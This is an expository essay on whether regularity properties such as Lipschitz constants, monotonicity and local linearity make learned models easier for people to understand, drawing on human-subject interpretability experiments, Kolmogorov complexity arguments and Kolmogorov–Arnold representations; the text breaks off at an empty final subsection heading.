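# Do smoothness and other regularity properties make learned models easier for people to understand?

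## Regularity properties, and how understanding is tested

A machine-learning model is a function that takes in numbers describing a case and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a category. Training fits the function to data, and a large model ends up with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which nobody can read like a formula. Interpretability research looks for ways to make such functions understandable to people. One idea is to prefer functions that behave regularly, meaning that as the input changes, the output changes slowly, keeps moving in one direction, or follows a nearly straight line over short distances. Mathematicians have defined these regularity properties precisely, and engineers can push a model towards several of them during training. Mathematics alone can't show whether people then understand the model better.

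A small example helps with the definitions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted a model to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $840,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet. It is about as regular as a model can be. A more flexible model might let the value of an extra square foot fall in very large apartments, jump at 1,000 square feet, or depend on the number of bathrooms. Each regularity property rules out some of these variations.

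### The properties

*Additivity* means that the output is a sum of separate functions, each of one input feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The apartment model is additive. Adding a term such as 100 × bathrooms × square feet would make it non-additive, because the value of a bathroom would then depend on the floor area. Additive models are useful in practice because a person can look at them one feature at a time, by plotting each fᵢ as a curve (a shape plot). But additivity does not limit the curves' shapes. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) shows plots of the same feature that range from smooth curves to staircases, depending on which kind of generalized additive model (GAM) produced them.

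The next three properties are easiest to define for a single curve of this sort. A *turning point* is a local maximum or minimum, where the curve stops rising and starts falling or the reverse; if the curve has a slope f′(x), the slope changes sign there. The parabola x² has one, at zero. Kruschel and colleagues call turning points "kinks", though elsewhere a kink usually means a sharp corner. A curve is *monotone* if it never reverses direction: either f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, or f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. The apartment price is monotone in floor area, since more space never lowers it. *Total variation* is the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls. Between a and b it equals ∫ₐᵇ |f′(x)| dx for a curve with a continuous slope, and for other curves it is the least upper bound on the sums |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + … over points taken in order. A curve that climbs by 10 and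 then drops by 10 has a total variation of 20.

The *Lipschitz constant* limits steepness. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. With the number of bathrooms held fixed, the apartment model has L = 1,000, in dollars per square foot. Quote the price in thousands of dollars and the same model has L = 1. Nobody understands it a thousand times better as a result, so a bare value of L means very little until one knows the units and how far the inputs usually range.

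A function is *differentiable* if its curve has a definite slope at every point, meaning that (f(x + h) − f(x))/h approaches a single value as h shrinks to zero. The function x² is differentiable, but |x| isn't, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. However, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while x² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because it keeps getting steeper. People use "smooth" to mean either differentiable or having a finite Lipschitz constant, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

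Last comes *local linearity*: around each input, some straight-line function g stays close to f. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, measure the closeness as an average squared error,

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn at random from a neighbourhood Nₓ of x

Lower scores are better. When g is the model's own formula, the apartment model scores exactly zero around every input, and it would still score zero with coefficients a hundred times larger. Plumb and colleagues point out that a large Lipschitz constant or total variation doesn't show that a function is hard to explain locally, because a steep straight line has both. On their account, what matters is the variation left over after subtracting the linear part.

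### Three functions that separate them

Three functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show that these properties are distinct, rather than degrees of a single quality.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Total variation | Turning points | Monotone | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | 50 | 50 | 0 | yes | yes |
| sin(100x)/100 | 1 | about 0.63 | 32 | no | yes |
| 0 below x = 0.5, and 1 from there on | none finite | 1 | 0 | yes | not at 0.5 |

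The sine function has slope cos(100x), which stays between −1 and 1, so L = 1. Over the input range, 100x runs from 0 to 100 radians, which is almost sixteen full waves, each with one peak and one trough. The peaks are only 0.01 high. No value of L is large enough for the step, because two inputs on either side of 0.5 differ in output by 1 however close together they are.

The sine's Lipschitz constant is fifty times smaller than that of 50x, and its total variation is about eighty times smaller, but it has far more turning points. Which of the two is easier to understand depends on what people are asked. If someone has to state the sine's output at x = 0.37 to within 0.01, "zero" is a correct answer, as it is for every other x. But hardly anyone could say without a calculator whether the output goes up or down between 0.37 and 0.38. Both questions are trivial for 50x, and also for the step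 function once the person remembers where the step is. So a claim that some property "improves interpretability" is incomplete until someone specifies what people are supposed to be able to do.

### What a person who understands a model can do

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, similarly complained that papers across the field called models interpretable without a shared idea of what the word meant. The strictest meaning Lipton distinguished is *simulatability*. A person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once and, given an input and the model's parameters, step through every calculation in reasonable time. The requirement can apply to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the two may differ a lot. A decision tree (a branching series of yes/no questions) can have thousands of branches while any single case passes through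 only a dozen. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that a large enough linear model or deep enough tree fails under any interpretation of the word.

This definition includes no condition on slopes or turning points. A person can simulate a jagged function given as a six-row table, but not a linear one with ten thousand coefficients. If regularity affects simulatability, it must do so indirectly, for instance by letting people estimate an output without doing the full calculation.

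Lipton's second notion, *decomposability*, fits additive models better. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by simulatability and decomposability, and counts shape functions among the parts that people should be able to analyse separately.

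Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Researchers can evaluate it with experts doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, or with laypeople doing a simplified version of it. They can also evaluate it without people, by computing a proxy measure such as the number of rules in a model. Proxies cost less than experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim held that they are most appropriate once such experiments have already validated the kind of model or the kind of *regularizer* (a penalty in training that pushes the model towards some property). The Lipschitz constant, total variation, the count of turning points and the local-linearity error are all proxy measures, because a computer can evaluate them without human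 participants.

Experimenters have used five main tests with people, and each has its own blind spot.

The most direct test is *simulation*, in which researchers show a person an input and ask what the model will output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with the apartment model in the first of four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. Each person saw a model with either two or eight features, with or without its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none. The experiment shows clearly that presentation affects how well people can simulate a model, but a person who can see a short formula can get the right answer by arithmetic without knowing where the model goes wrong.

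The same experiments also tested whether people *notice the model's errors*. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at about $1.5 million, which is far too much, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms there are. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price *less* than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the odd mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. They tested one linear model in one domain on laypeople, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the results show that people who can simulate a model well don't necessarily detect its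 errors well. One weakness of the test is that it partly measures what people know about apartments, since someone can reject an implausible price on common sense without understanding the model.

*Predicting the effect of a change* is the task regularity seems most likely to make easier, since monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect and the Lipschitz constant limits its size. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules and asked whether swapping one feature of a case for another would change whether a recommendation was correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the reverse task, in which a person is given an input and an output and asked what would have to change to get a different output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used questions about how a formula behaves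 as one variable moves across an interval as a measure of decomposability. These tests cover only the changes the experimenter thought to include. A person may do well on one-feature changes near typical cases but be unable to predict what happens when two features interact.

Another test is *completing a task with an explanation*. Plumb and colleagues gave people a house-price model they couldn't see into, plus a local linear explanation of its current prediction. They asked people to raise the predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, and counted the steps. This is closer to what explanations are for, e.g. telling a rejected applicant what to change, but luck can affect the score. Some participants preferred the model with the less accurate explanations because they reached the target easily with it. Plumb and colleagues attributed this to unexpected jumps in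 the price that happened to land in the range.

*Self-reported effort* is the easiest measure to collect. Kruschel and colleagues asked people to rate shape plots on a nine-point scale of mental effort. Effort matters because people give up on things that tire them, but a plot can feel easy and still mislead. People's stated opinions also sometimes differ from their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model without them, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not replicate in the second experiment. Because self-reports can be misleading, Lage and colleagues recorded accuracy, response time and perceived difficulty separately.

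Most papers in the field run none of these tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a literature database, and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them (0.7%). The true share must be higher, because the search relied on finding phrases in titles and abstracts that join "human" or "user" to words like "test", "feedback" or "interview". The published list omits "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated with users. Even at that rate, most claims about interpretability rest on proxies. Some of the human evaluations that Suh and colleagues found consisted of a yes-or-no question about whether people thought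 the method was explainable.

### Two positions

One position is that regularity directly helps people understand a model. A person who knows that a curve never switches between rising and falling can fill in the values between two known points, and a person who has seen how a model treats one apartment can apply what they learned to a similar one. If this is right, people should do better on at least some of the five tests when the model is made more regular and nothing else changes.

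The other position is that regularity helps only approximation and verification. If a function can't change quickly, it is easier to replace with a simpler one to within a known error, and it is easier to prove, for example, that no small change to an input will flip a decision. Neither benefit requires anyone to understand the function. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function). Rao derives how complex an explanation of a Lipschitz function must be for a given error, and this complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The result is about functions and programs, and Rao did not test explanations on people.

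The two positions overlap when a model is nearly linear around each input. A linear explanation of the model will then be accurate, and a person may do better with an accurate explanation than with a bad one. Regularity has helped that person, but only through an approximation that somebody computed and showed them. Which position this supports depends on whether regularity would also have helped without the explanation, and an experiment can show that only if it includes people who didn't get one.

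## Why a short description can leave behaviour hard to understand

Some very short programs behave in ways that nobody can predict, so a short description doesn't guarantee that people will understand a function. People might still understand short functions better than long ones, and Rao builds this assumption into the definition of an interpretable function. If the assumption holds, regularity could help people just by making a function easier to replace with a shorter one.

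### Counting bits

The *description length* of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it in some language. The apartment formula, typed as 350000\*b+1000\*s-260000, has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits per character. A price list for one, two or three bathrooms and every whole number of square feet from 300 to 3,000 would have 8,103 entries. The formula is much shorter because the prices follow a pattern.

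*Kolmogorov complexity* uses the language of a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and takes the shortest program that does the job:

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. No algorithm can compute K(g) for every g, so in practice people write programs for g and use their lengths as upper bounds on K(g). Rao calls the set of all functions with K(g) ≤ k an *interpretability class*, where the threshold k represents "the cognitive capacity available for understanding the function". The class contains at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions, because there are at most that many programs of k bits or fewer.

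Rao then supposes that people have a particular threshold, k_human. If a model's complexity is above it, people can't understand any exact explanation of the model, because an exact explanation computes the same function and so has the same complexity. Rao concludes from this that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand, and negligible error all at once.

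That conclusion uses only half of the definition, that anything a person can understand has a short program. An argument that regularity makes models easier to understand would need the converse, that people can understand anything with a short program. For example, Rao's proof that Lipschitz functions have explanations of limited length is relevant to human understanding only if people can understand explanations of that length.

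It is also unclear whether capable models must have long programs. Rao estimates a neural network's complexity from its number of parameters, but that gives only an upper limit. Suppose a network with 100 million parameters learns a board game purely by playing against itself, on a computer that repeats every calculation exactly. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 1.6 billion bits. But the rules of the game, the training code and one random seed determine all of them, and those might fit in a thousand lines of code, or about 320,000 bits at 40 characters a line. A program that repeats the training and then runs the resulting network is a valid program for the network's function. Someone who has read it knows how the network was produced but not why it ranks one move above another.

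### The choice of computer

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov independently proved a limit on how much. For any two universal computers U₁ and U₂ there is a constant c such that

|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c for every function g

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities on the two computers. To run a U₁ program on U₂, one puts an interpreter in front of it, i.e. a U₂ program that imitates U₁. The result is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every g. Rao relies on this *invariance theorem* to treat the choice of computer as harmless, since a fixed constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions.

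But k_human is a limit on functions simple enough for a person to understand, and at that scale the constant can outweigh everything else. For any universal computer U and any trained network f, however large, we can define a new computer that computes f when the program is the single bit 1. Every other program must start with 0, and the new computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as U would. This computer is universal, and f has a complexity of one bit on it.

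That example is contrived, but everyday programming languages differ in the same way. An interpreter for a popular language can take up megabytes, which is tens of millions of bits, while a page of 3,000 characters takes up only 24,000 bits. The constant would be small if we allowed only computers with almost nothing built in, because interpreters between two of those can be very short. But there is little reason to expect length on such a computer to match difficulty for a person, who already has arithmetic, a native language and decades of experience.

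### Short programs with unpredictable outputs

A more serious problem than the choice of computer is that a short program can behave in ways that are hard to understand. For example, a lender could approve an application whenever the first bit of its SHA-256 hash is 1. SHA-256 is a *cryptographic hash function*, a standard procedure that turns any file into a 256-bit string. It cuts the file into blocks and mixes each block into the result through 64 rounds of addition, bit rotation and simple logic. The code fits on a page or two, and its 64 round constants are computed from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. For any k above a few tens of thousands of bits, this model would normally count as interpretable under Rao's definition. Rao proves that a function of complexity C has an explanation of C bits with zero error, because the function can serve as its own explanation.

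Yet no one knows how to predict the lender's decisions without doing the calculation, which takes 600 additions of 32-bit numbers for a very short application, plus the rotations and logical operations. Changing one letter of the application changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, so the new decision is effectively another coin toss. Cryptographers have been looking for a shortcut since 2001 without finding one, though nobody has proved that none exists.

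An expert does understand some useful things about this model. About half of all applications will succeed whatever the applicants earn, and a rejected applicant who adds a comma and reapplies has about an even chance of success. But the expert understands this from knowing what hash functions are for, and most people could read the code closely without noticing it.

From the outside, a random function looks much like the hash-based lender. Rao considers yes-or-no functions of n bits whose answers come from coin tosses, and states that for almost all of them, every explanation shorter than nearly 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because a program that stores the right answers for 60% of the inputs and says "no" to the rest needs about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits and is wrong on only about 20%. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 ×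 2ⁿ bits, which is enough to show that a typical random function has no short and accurate explanation. The hash-based lender does have one, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low while a typical random function's is very high, but a person who has to guess the next decision does equally badly with both.

The hash works on strings of bits, where slopes and turning points don't apply directly, but the map f(x) = 4x(1 − x) shows the same problem for an ordinary curve. It maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, and its graph is a single hump. Applying it repeatedly to its own output barely lengthens the program, since only the number of repetitions changes, but the graph becomes extremely irregular.

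| Repetitions | Turning points | Total variation | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

The Lipschitz constants come from the slope at 0, where the curve is steepest. The map has slope 4 there and sends 0 to itself, so each repetition multiplies the slope by 4, and 20 repetitions give a slope of 4²⁰. After 20 repetitions, a starting value of 0.3 gives about 0.942, while 0.300001 gives about 0.033.

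Writing x as sin²θ makes this easier to understand, because each repetition then doubles the angle θ. Someone who knows this can see why small differences grow and can work out that about a third of starting points end up below 0.25, but they still need a calculator to find where 0.3 ends up.

Ordinary neural networks can produce the same effect. Two standard units are enough to compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Chaining twenty copies, each feeding the next, takes 40 units and produces a graph with more than a million straight pieces. A small number of units therefore doesn't guarantee simple behaviour, though training may never produce such a network.

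A measure that counted running time as well as length would still leave out how much people benefit from shortcuts they know. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 500,500 immediately.

Short programs can also be very easy to understand. A threshold rule such as "approve if income is at least $30,000" is a step function, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet people can predict its output for any applicant and tell a rejected applicant exactly what would have to change. A ranking by Lipschitz constant therefore wrongly places the rule as harder to understand than the map after 20 repetitions. Counting turning points gives the right order, since the rule has none and the repeated map has over a million.

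### One-variable curves that nobody can read

Regularity becomes more important when the description consists of curves. Shape plots work for additive models, but most functions aren't additive. Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables were impossible to construct even from functions of two. Arnold refuted this, and in 1957 Kolmogorov proved something stronger. Every continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1 has the form

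f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ φ_q(ψ_q1(x₁) + … + ψ_qn(xₙ)), summed over q = 1, …, 2n + 1

where every φ and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. With two inputs there are ten inner functions (the ψs) and five outer functions (the φs). If people can read shape plots, it might seem that fifteen plots would let them read any continuous function of two variables.

A simplified version of the idea shows why this doesn't work. Suppose x and y are two-decimal numbers from 0 to 0.99, such as 0.37 and 0.52. Then x + y/100 = 0.3752 contains the digits of both, so any function f(x, y) can be written as a function of this sum alone. The inner functions, x and y/100, are straight lines. The outer function has to recover x and y from the sum, so it amounts to a list of f's 10,000 values. Even for the simple function f(x, y) = y, the outer function's graph is a sawtooth that climbs from 0 to 0.99 a hundred times.

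*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) describes the same difficulty in the exact theorem, where the outer function can vary wildly even if f is smooth. The inner functions need not depend on f, as *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so the outer functions must represent everything specific to f.

Without the rounding, the inner functions get complicated too. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, compares them to the Devil's staircase, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. Kolmogorov's construction replaces each flat step with smaller steps and repeats this forever, so the finished curve always rises and has detail at every scale. Some roughness is unavoidable, because the theorem fails if all the one-variable functions must have continuous slopes.

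Girosi and Poggio (1989) argued in *Representation Properties of Networks* that Kolmogorov's theorem was irrelevant to neural networks. In Kurkova's summary, they objected that the inner functions are highly nonsmooth, and that the outer functions depend on f, so no formula with a fixed set of adjustable parameters covers them. Kurkova replied that a network only has to approximate f. Staircases with finitely many steps are enough for that, and the S-shaped curves that networks already use can approximate the steps. Each staircase works on a grid of small boxes with gaps between them. With 2n + 1 shifted grids, every point falls inside a box in most of them, because at most n grids can have a gap there.

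Kurkova answers Girosi and Poggio's objection about approximation. The size of her network depends on the permitted error and on how quickly f can change, so regularity in f makes the network smaller. But the outer staircases still list f's values at selected points, and a person learns little from looking at them.

More regular inner curves wouldn't help much either. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists work by Fridman on making them smoother, and an algorithm by Actor and Knepley for inner functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. Even if an inner curve always rises and has a limited slope, the outer function still has to unpack the result. Schmidt-Hieber found a modified representation in which the outer function inherits f's smoothness, but the complexity then moves to the inner part, which takes most of the layers in the corresponding network to approximate.

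The theorem also extends to discontinuous functions, according to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026). Every function has a representation of this kind, so the existence of one does not indicate whether people can understand the function.

*KAN* (2024) revived the idea with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn one-variable curves and combine them by addition. It acknowledges that the theorem's own curves can be fractal and perhaps impossible to learn. Its answer is to drop the fixed formula and allow any number of layers of any width, in the hope that smooth curves will then be enough. It argues that most functions in science and daily life are often smooth and have a sparse structure, meaning that each step combines only a few quantities. *Singularity Formation* (2026) gives the same answer in nearly the same words.

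The answer is plausible for many formulas, including the product that would make the apartment model non-additive. For positive numbers,

bathrooms × square feet = exp(log bathrooms + log square feet)

and this involves only three gentle curves without a single turning point. Reading them is still harder than reading an additive model. A person who sees the plots has to recognise two logarithms and an exponential to realise that the network is multiplying, and misreading a logarithm by 0.05 changes the answer by about 5%. The lecture notes describe these networks as a blend of the theorem, explainability and *symbolic regression*, which means searching for a formula that fits. A formula would remove this particular difficulty. The case made in *KAN* for smooth curves, though, concerns which functions have them and whether a network can learn them. Whether people can read the result is a separate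 question, which calls for a simulation test.

### Two accounts of understanding

Philosophers of science have discussed similar problems about theories. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2005) propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the context and can change over time.

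The threshold rule easily passes a version of this test for learned models. The map after 20 repetitions fails for most people, but someone who knows about the doubling angle can predict much of what it does. The function and its shortest program are the same for both people, so a single threshold k can't separate what is understandable from what isn't.

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) is closer to Rao's view. It argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers a few rules and the general shape of the proof, and rebuilds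 the rest.

Wilkenfeld, though, only gives credit for compression that a person can use. The student's system had a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), from which one can define "and", "or" and "not". It is more economical than the usual systems, but most people find it much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld also denies that someone who only knows which button starts a program understands much about its predictions. Scientists who rely on computers do understand their subject, partly because they know what kind of result to expect. Requiring that a person can use the compression is quite different from counting bits on a universal computer, which can decode anything.

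Wilkenfeld argues that recognising a theory's consequences follows directly from having this kind of compressed knowledge. But someone with an extraordinary memory who could calculate SHA-256 in their head would have a short description and could produce correct outputs from it. On Wilkenfeld's definition, they would seem to understand the hash-based lender better than anyone else, though by de Regt and Dieks's criterion they would only be calculating.

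Wilkenfeld could reply that a list of decisions isn't useful information, because applicants want to know what separates approval from refusal. That seems right, but the account then depends mostly on usefulness. Wilkenfeld anticipates this worry, answering that understanding means applying a little stored information to many new cases, so the ratio between the two must matter. But the mental calculator has an excellent ratio, and that ratio doesn't help much. *Compressing Graphs* proposes a related model in which the content of understanding is a compressible graph, which gives more weight to how the parts of a subject fit together.

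Another of Wilkenfeld's examples bears on regularity. Given 22 noisy data points, a person could remember them as a quadratic curve with some random error, or as a tenth-degree polynomial that fits more closely. The quadratic has one turning point, while the tenth-degree polynomial can have up to nine. Wilkenfeld prefers the quadratic because it will predict new data better, but concedes that the polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points alone.

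This argument for smooth curves applies to understanding the world, but not to understanding a model. If a model computes the tenth-degree polynomial, the wiggles are part of its behaviour, and someone who remembers the quadratic will predict its outputs wrongly. A smooth description is accurate only if the model itself is smooth.

### Measuring length in a person's own concepts

Defenders of description length can reasonably choose the person as the computer, and measure length in the concepts that a particular reader already has. For example, "White can force checkmate in two moves" is a short description for a chess player but a long one for somebody who first has to learn the rules.

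Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a similar view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings.) They link understanding to compression but doubt that a zip file is generally easier to understand than the original. They think the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and expectations, and on what the interpreter wants to use the explanation for.

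Measuring length this way solves the problem of the arbitrary constant, but the hash still has a short description and behaviour that is hard to understand. A programmer already knows addition, rotation and "exclusive or", and in those terms SHA-256 still takes only a page or two to describe. The repeated map needs only school arithmetic. One could allow only descriptions whose consequences the reader can foresee, but the result would no longer be a measure of length, and applying it would require testing the reader.

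A stronger defence is that learned models are rarely like hash functions. SHA-256 has no pattern that a learner could find, so training a model on examples of its outputs would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus mainly on networks that *generalise*, meaning that they do well on cases outside their training data, and argue that a network can do this only to the extent that it has learned real structure. If so, learned models as a group are much easier to understand than short programs in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks can also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. A network may also use patterns that no person can follow.

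Ayonrinde and Jaburi address that possibility with a conjecture they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is that *alien concepts* are absent or don't matter much. An alien concept is one that matters to a model's computation but that nobody can translate into human terms. In the principle's strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligences, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle covers intelligences that have implicit explanatory knowledge and belong to some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. They say that they offer no arguments that the principle is true, only that interpretability research can't succeed without it.

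The principle assumes people have as much time as they need, along with memory aids and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the universality of computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can understand any other mind in their class. But a person with pencil, paper and enough patience is already a universal computer. They can carry out all 600 additions for one loan application and still be no better at guessing the result for the next, so explanatory universality would have to mean more than being able to run a program.

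## Experiments on short rules, formulas and small models

If length limits what people can understand, they should do better when researchers shorten a description and change nothing else. Experiments have tested this with lists of rules, formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. Shortening a model usually makes it quicker to run by hand. But the number of lines or symbols is only a rough measure of difficulty, because some additions make a model much harder to use than others do, and on some tasks length makes no difference or even helps.

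### Running a model by hand

Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They used *decision sets*, lists of if-then rules that apply independently. The rules recommended meals to aliens in one version and prescribed them medicine in the other, so nobody could answer from what they already knew. In both versions people had three tasks: work out what the rules recommend, check whether a given recommendation follows from them, and judge the effect of swapping one feature of the case.

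The experimenters varied three kinds of complexity. *Model size* was the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). *Cognitive chunks* are intermediate concepts built from several conditions, and there were 1, 3 or 5 of them. Some decision sets defined each chunk once under a name and then used the name, while others wrote the conditions out in full. *Repeated terms* was the number of times the features of the case at hand appeared in the rules (2 to 5). The table gives the average extra time people took on questions they answered correctly.

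| Change to the rules | Medicine | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term per output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more chunk | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Going from one chunk to five therefore adds about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten adds about nine. Both chunk effects were statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Model size had a significant effect on time in only one version, which was the meals version according to the paper's text but the medicine version according to the p-values in its results table.

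None of the three kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty appeared as extra time. They recruited 900 people online but excluded all but 367, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who already handle this sort of logic well. They also wrote only one decision set for each combination of settings, so a quirk in one set could have shifted an estimate.

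Programmers shorten long programs by defining something once and reusing its name, but when Lage and colleagues did this in their rules, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer. This result counts against using length to measure difficulty. Lage and colleagues had expected naming to speed people up. They suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. They also mention a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts sometimes did speed people up, when people could recognise the concepts, so a name probably saves effort only if the reader doesn't have to look it up.

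Mathematical formulas show the same unevenness. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* is based on 334 responses to an online survey with eight multiple-choice questions per person. One question, for instance, asked which of four numbers was closest to (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) for given values of x₁ and x₂. People also rated their confidence. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by average confidence to get a percentage score, and fitted a linear model to it:

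score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. The non-arithmetic operations were powers, square roots, sines and cosines. A nesting is one of these operations applied directly to the result of another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Putting a cosine inside an existing sine lowers it by 8.6 points, as much as adding nine or ten variables, although it barely lengthens the formula.

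This is weak evidence for regularity. Sines and cosines add turning points, but square roots have none and carry the same penalty, and division counts as ordinary arithmetic even though 1/x becomes infinitely steep near zero. People may just find it hard to work out a cosine in their heads, and these explanations can't be told apart from the four counts alone. The fit is also imprecise, accounting for about half of the variation in 73 averaged data points. The respondents were unusual too, recruited from research departments, Twitter and an online forum for people who enjoy maths.

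Another possible measure is the number of operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a single input, which Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. In their example decision tree, one input takes five branches and 17 operations to reach an answer, and another takes ten branches and 32 operations.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Using made-up data, each person worked out by hand the yes-or-no answers of three models: a decision tree drawn as a flowchart, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), and a very small neural network. The experimenters then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer.

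| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so people did no better than chance at predicting how a change would affect the network. People took longer when there were more operations for all three kinds of model, and a few spent more than half an hour on a network. But accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for the trees. The networks all needed more operations than the regressions, so we can't tell from the data whether people struggled with the networks because of the amount of work or for some other reason.

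These results don't favour smoothness. As an input rises, the probability in a logistic regression changes smoothly and in one direction, while a tree's output jumps. People could have used this to answer the question about a change. If an input with a weight of 0.2 rises by 4, the weighted sum rises by 0.8, and the answer flips only if the sum crosses zero. The old sum was still on the screen, so one multiplication and one addition were enough, but only 62% of people answered correctly.

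The comparison isn't a fair test of smoothness, though, because following the flowchart only required comparing values, while the regression required several multiplications and an exponential. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants never understood the arithmetic tasks. The result does suggest that a regular function won't help people who don't notice the regularity or don't know how to use it.

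### Learning a rule from examples

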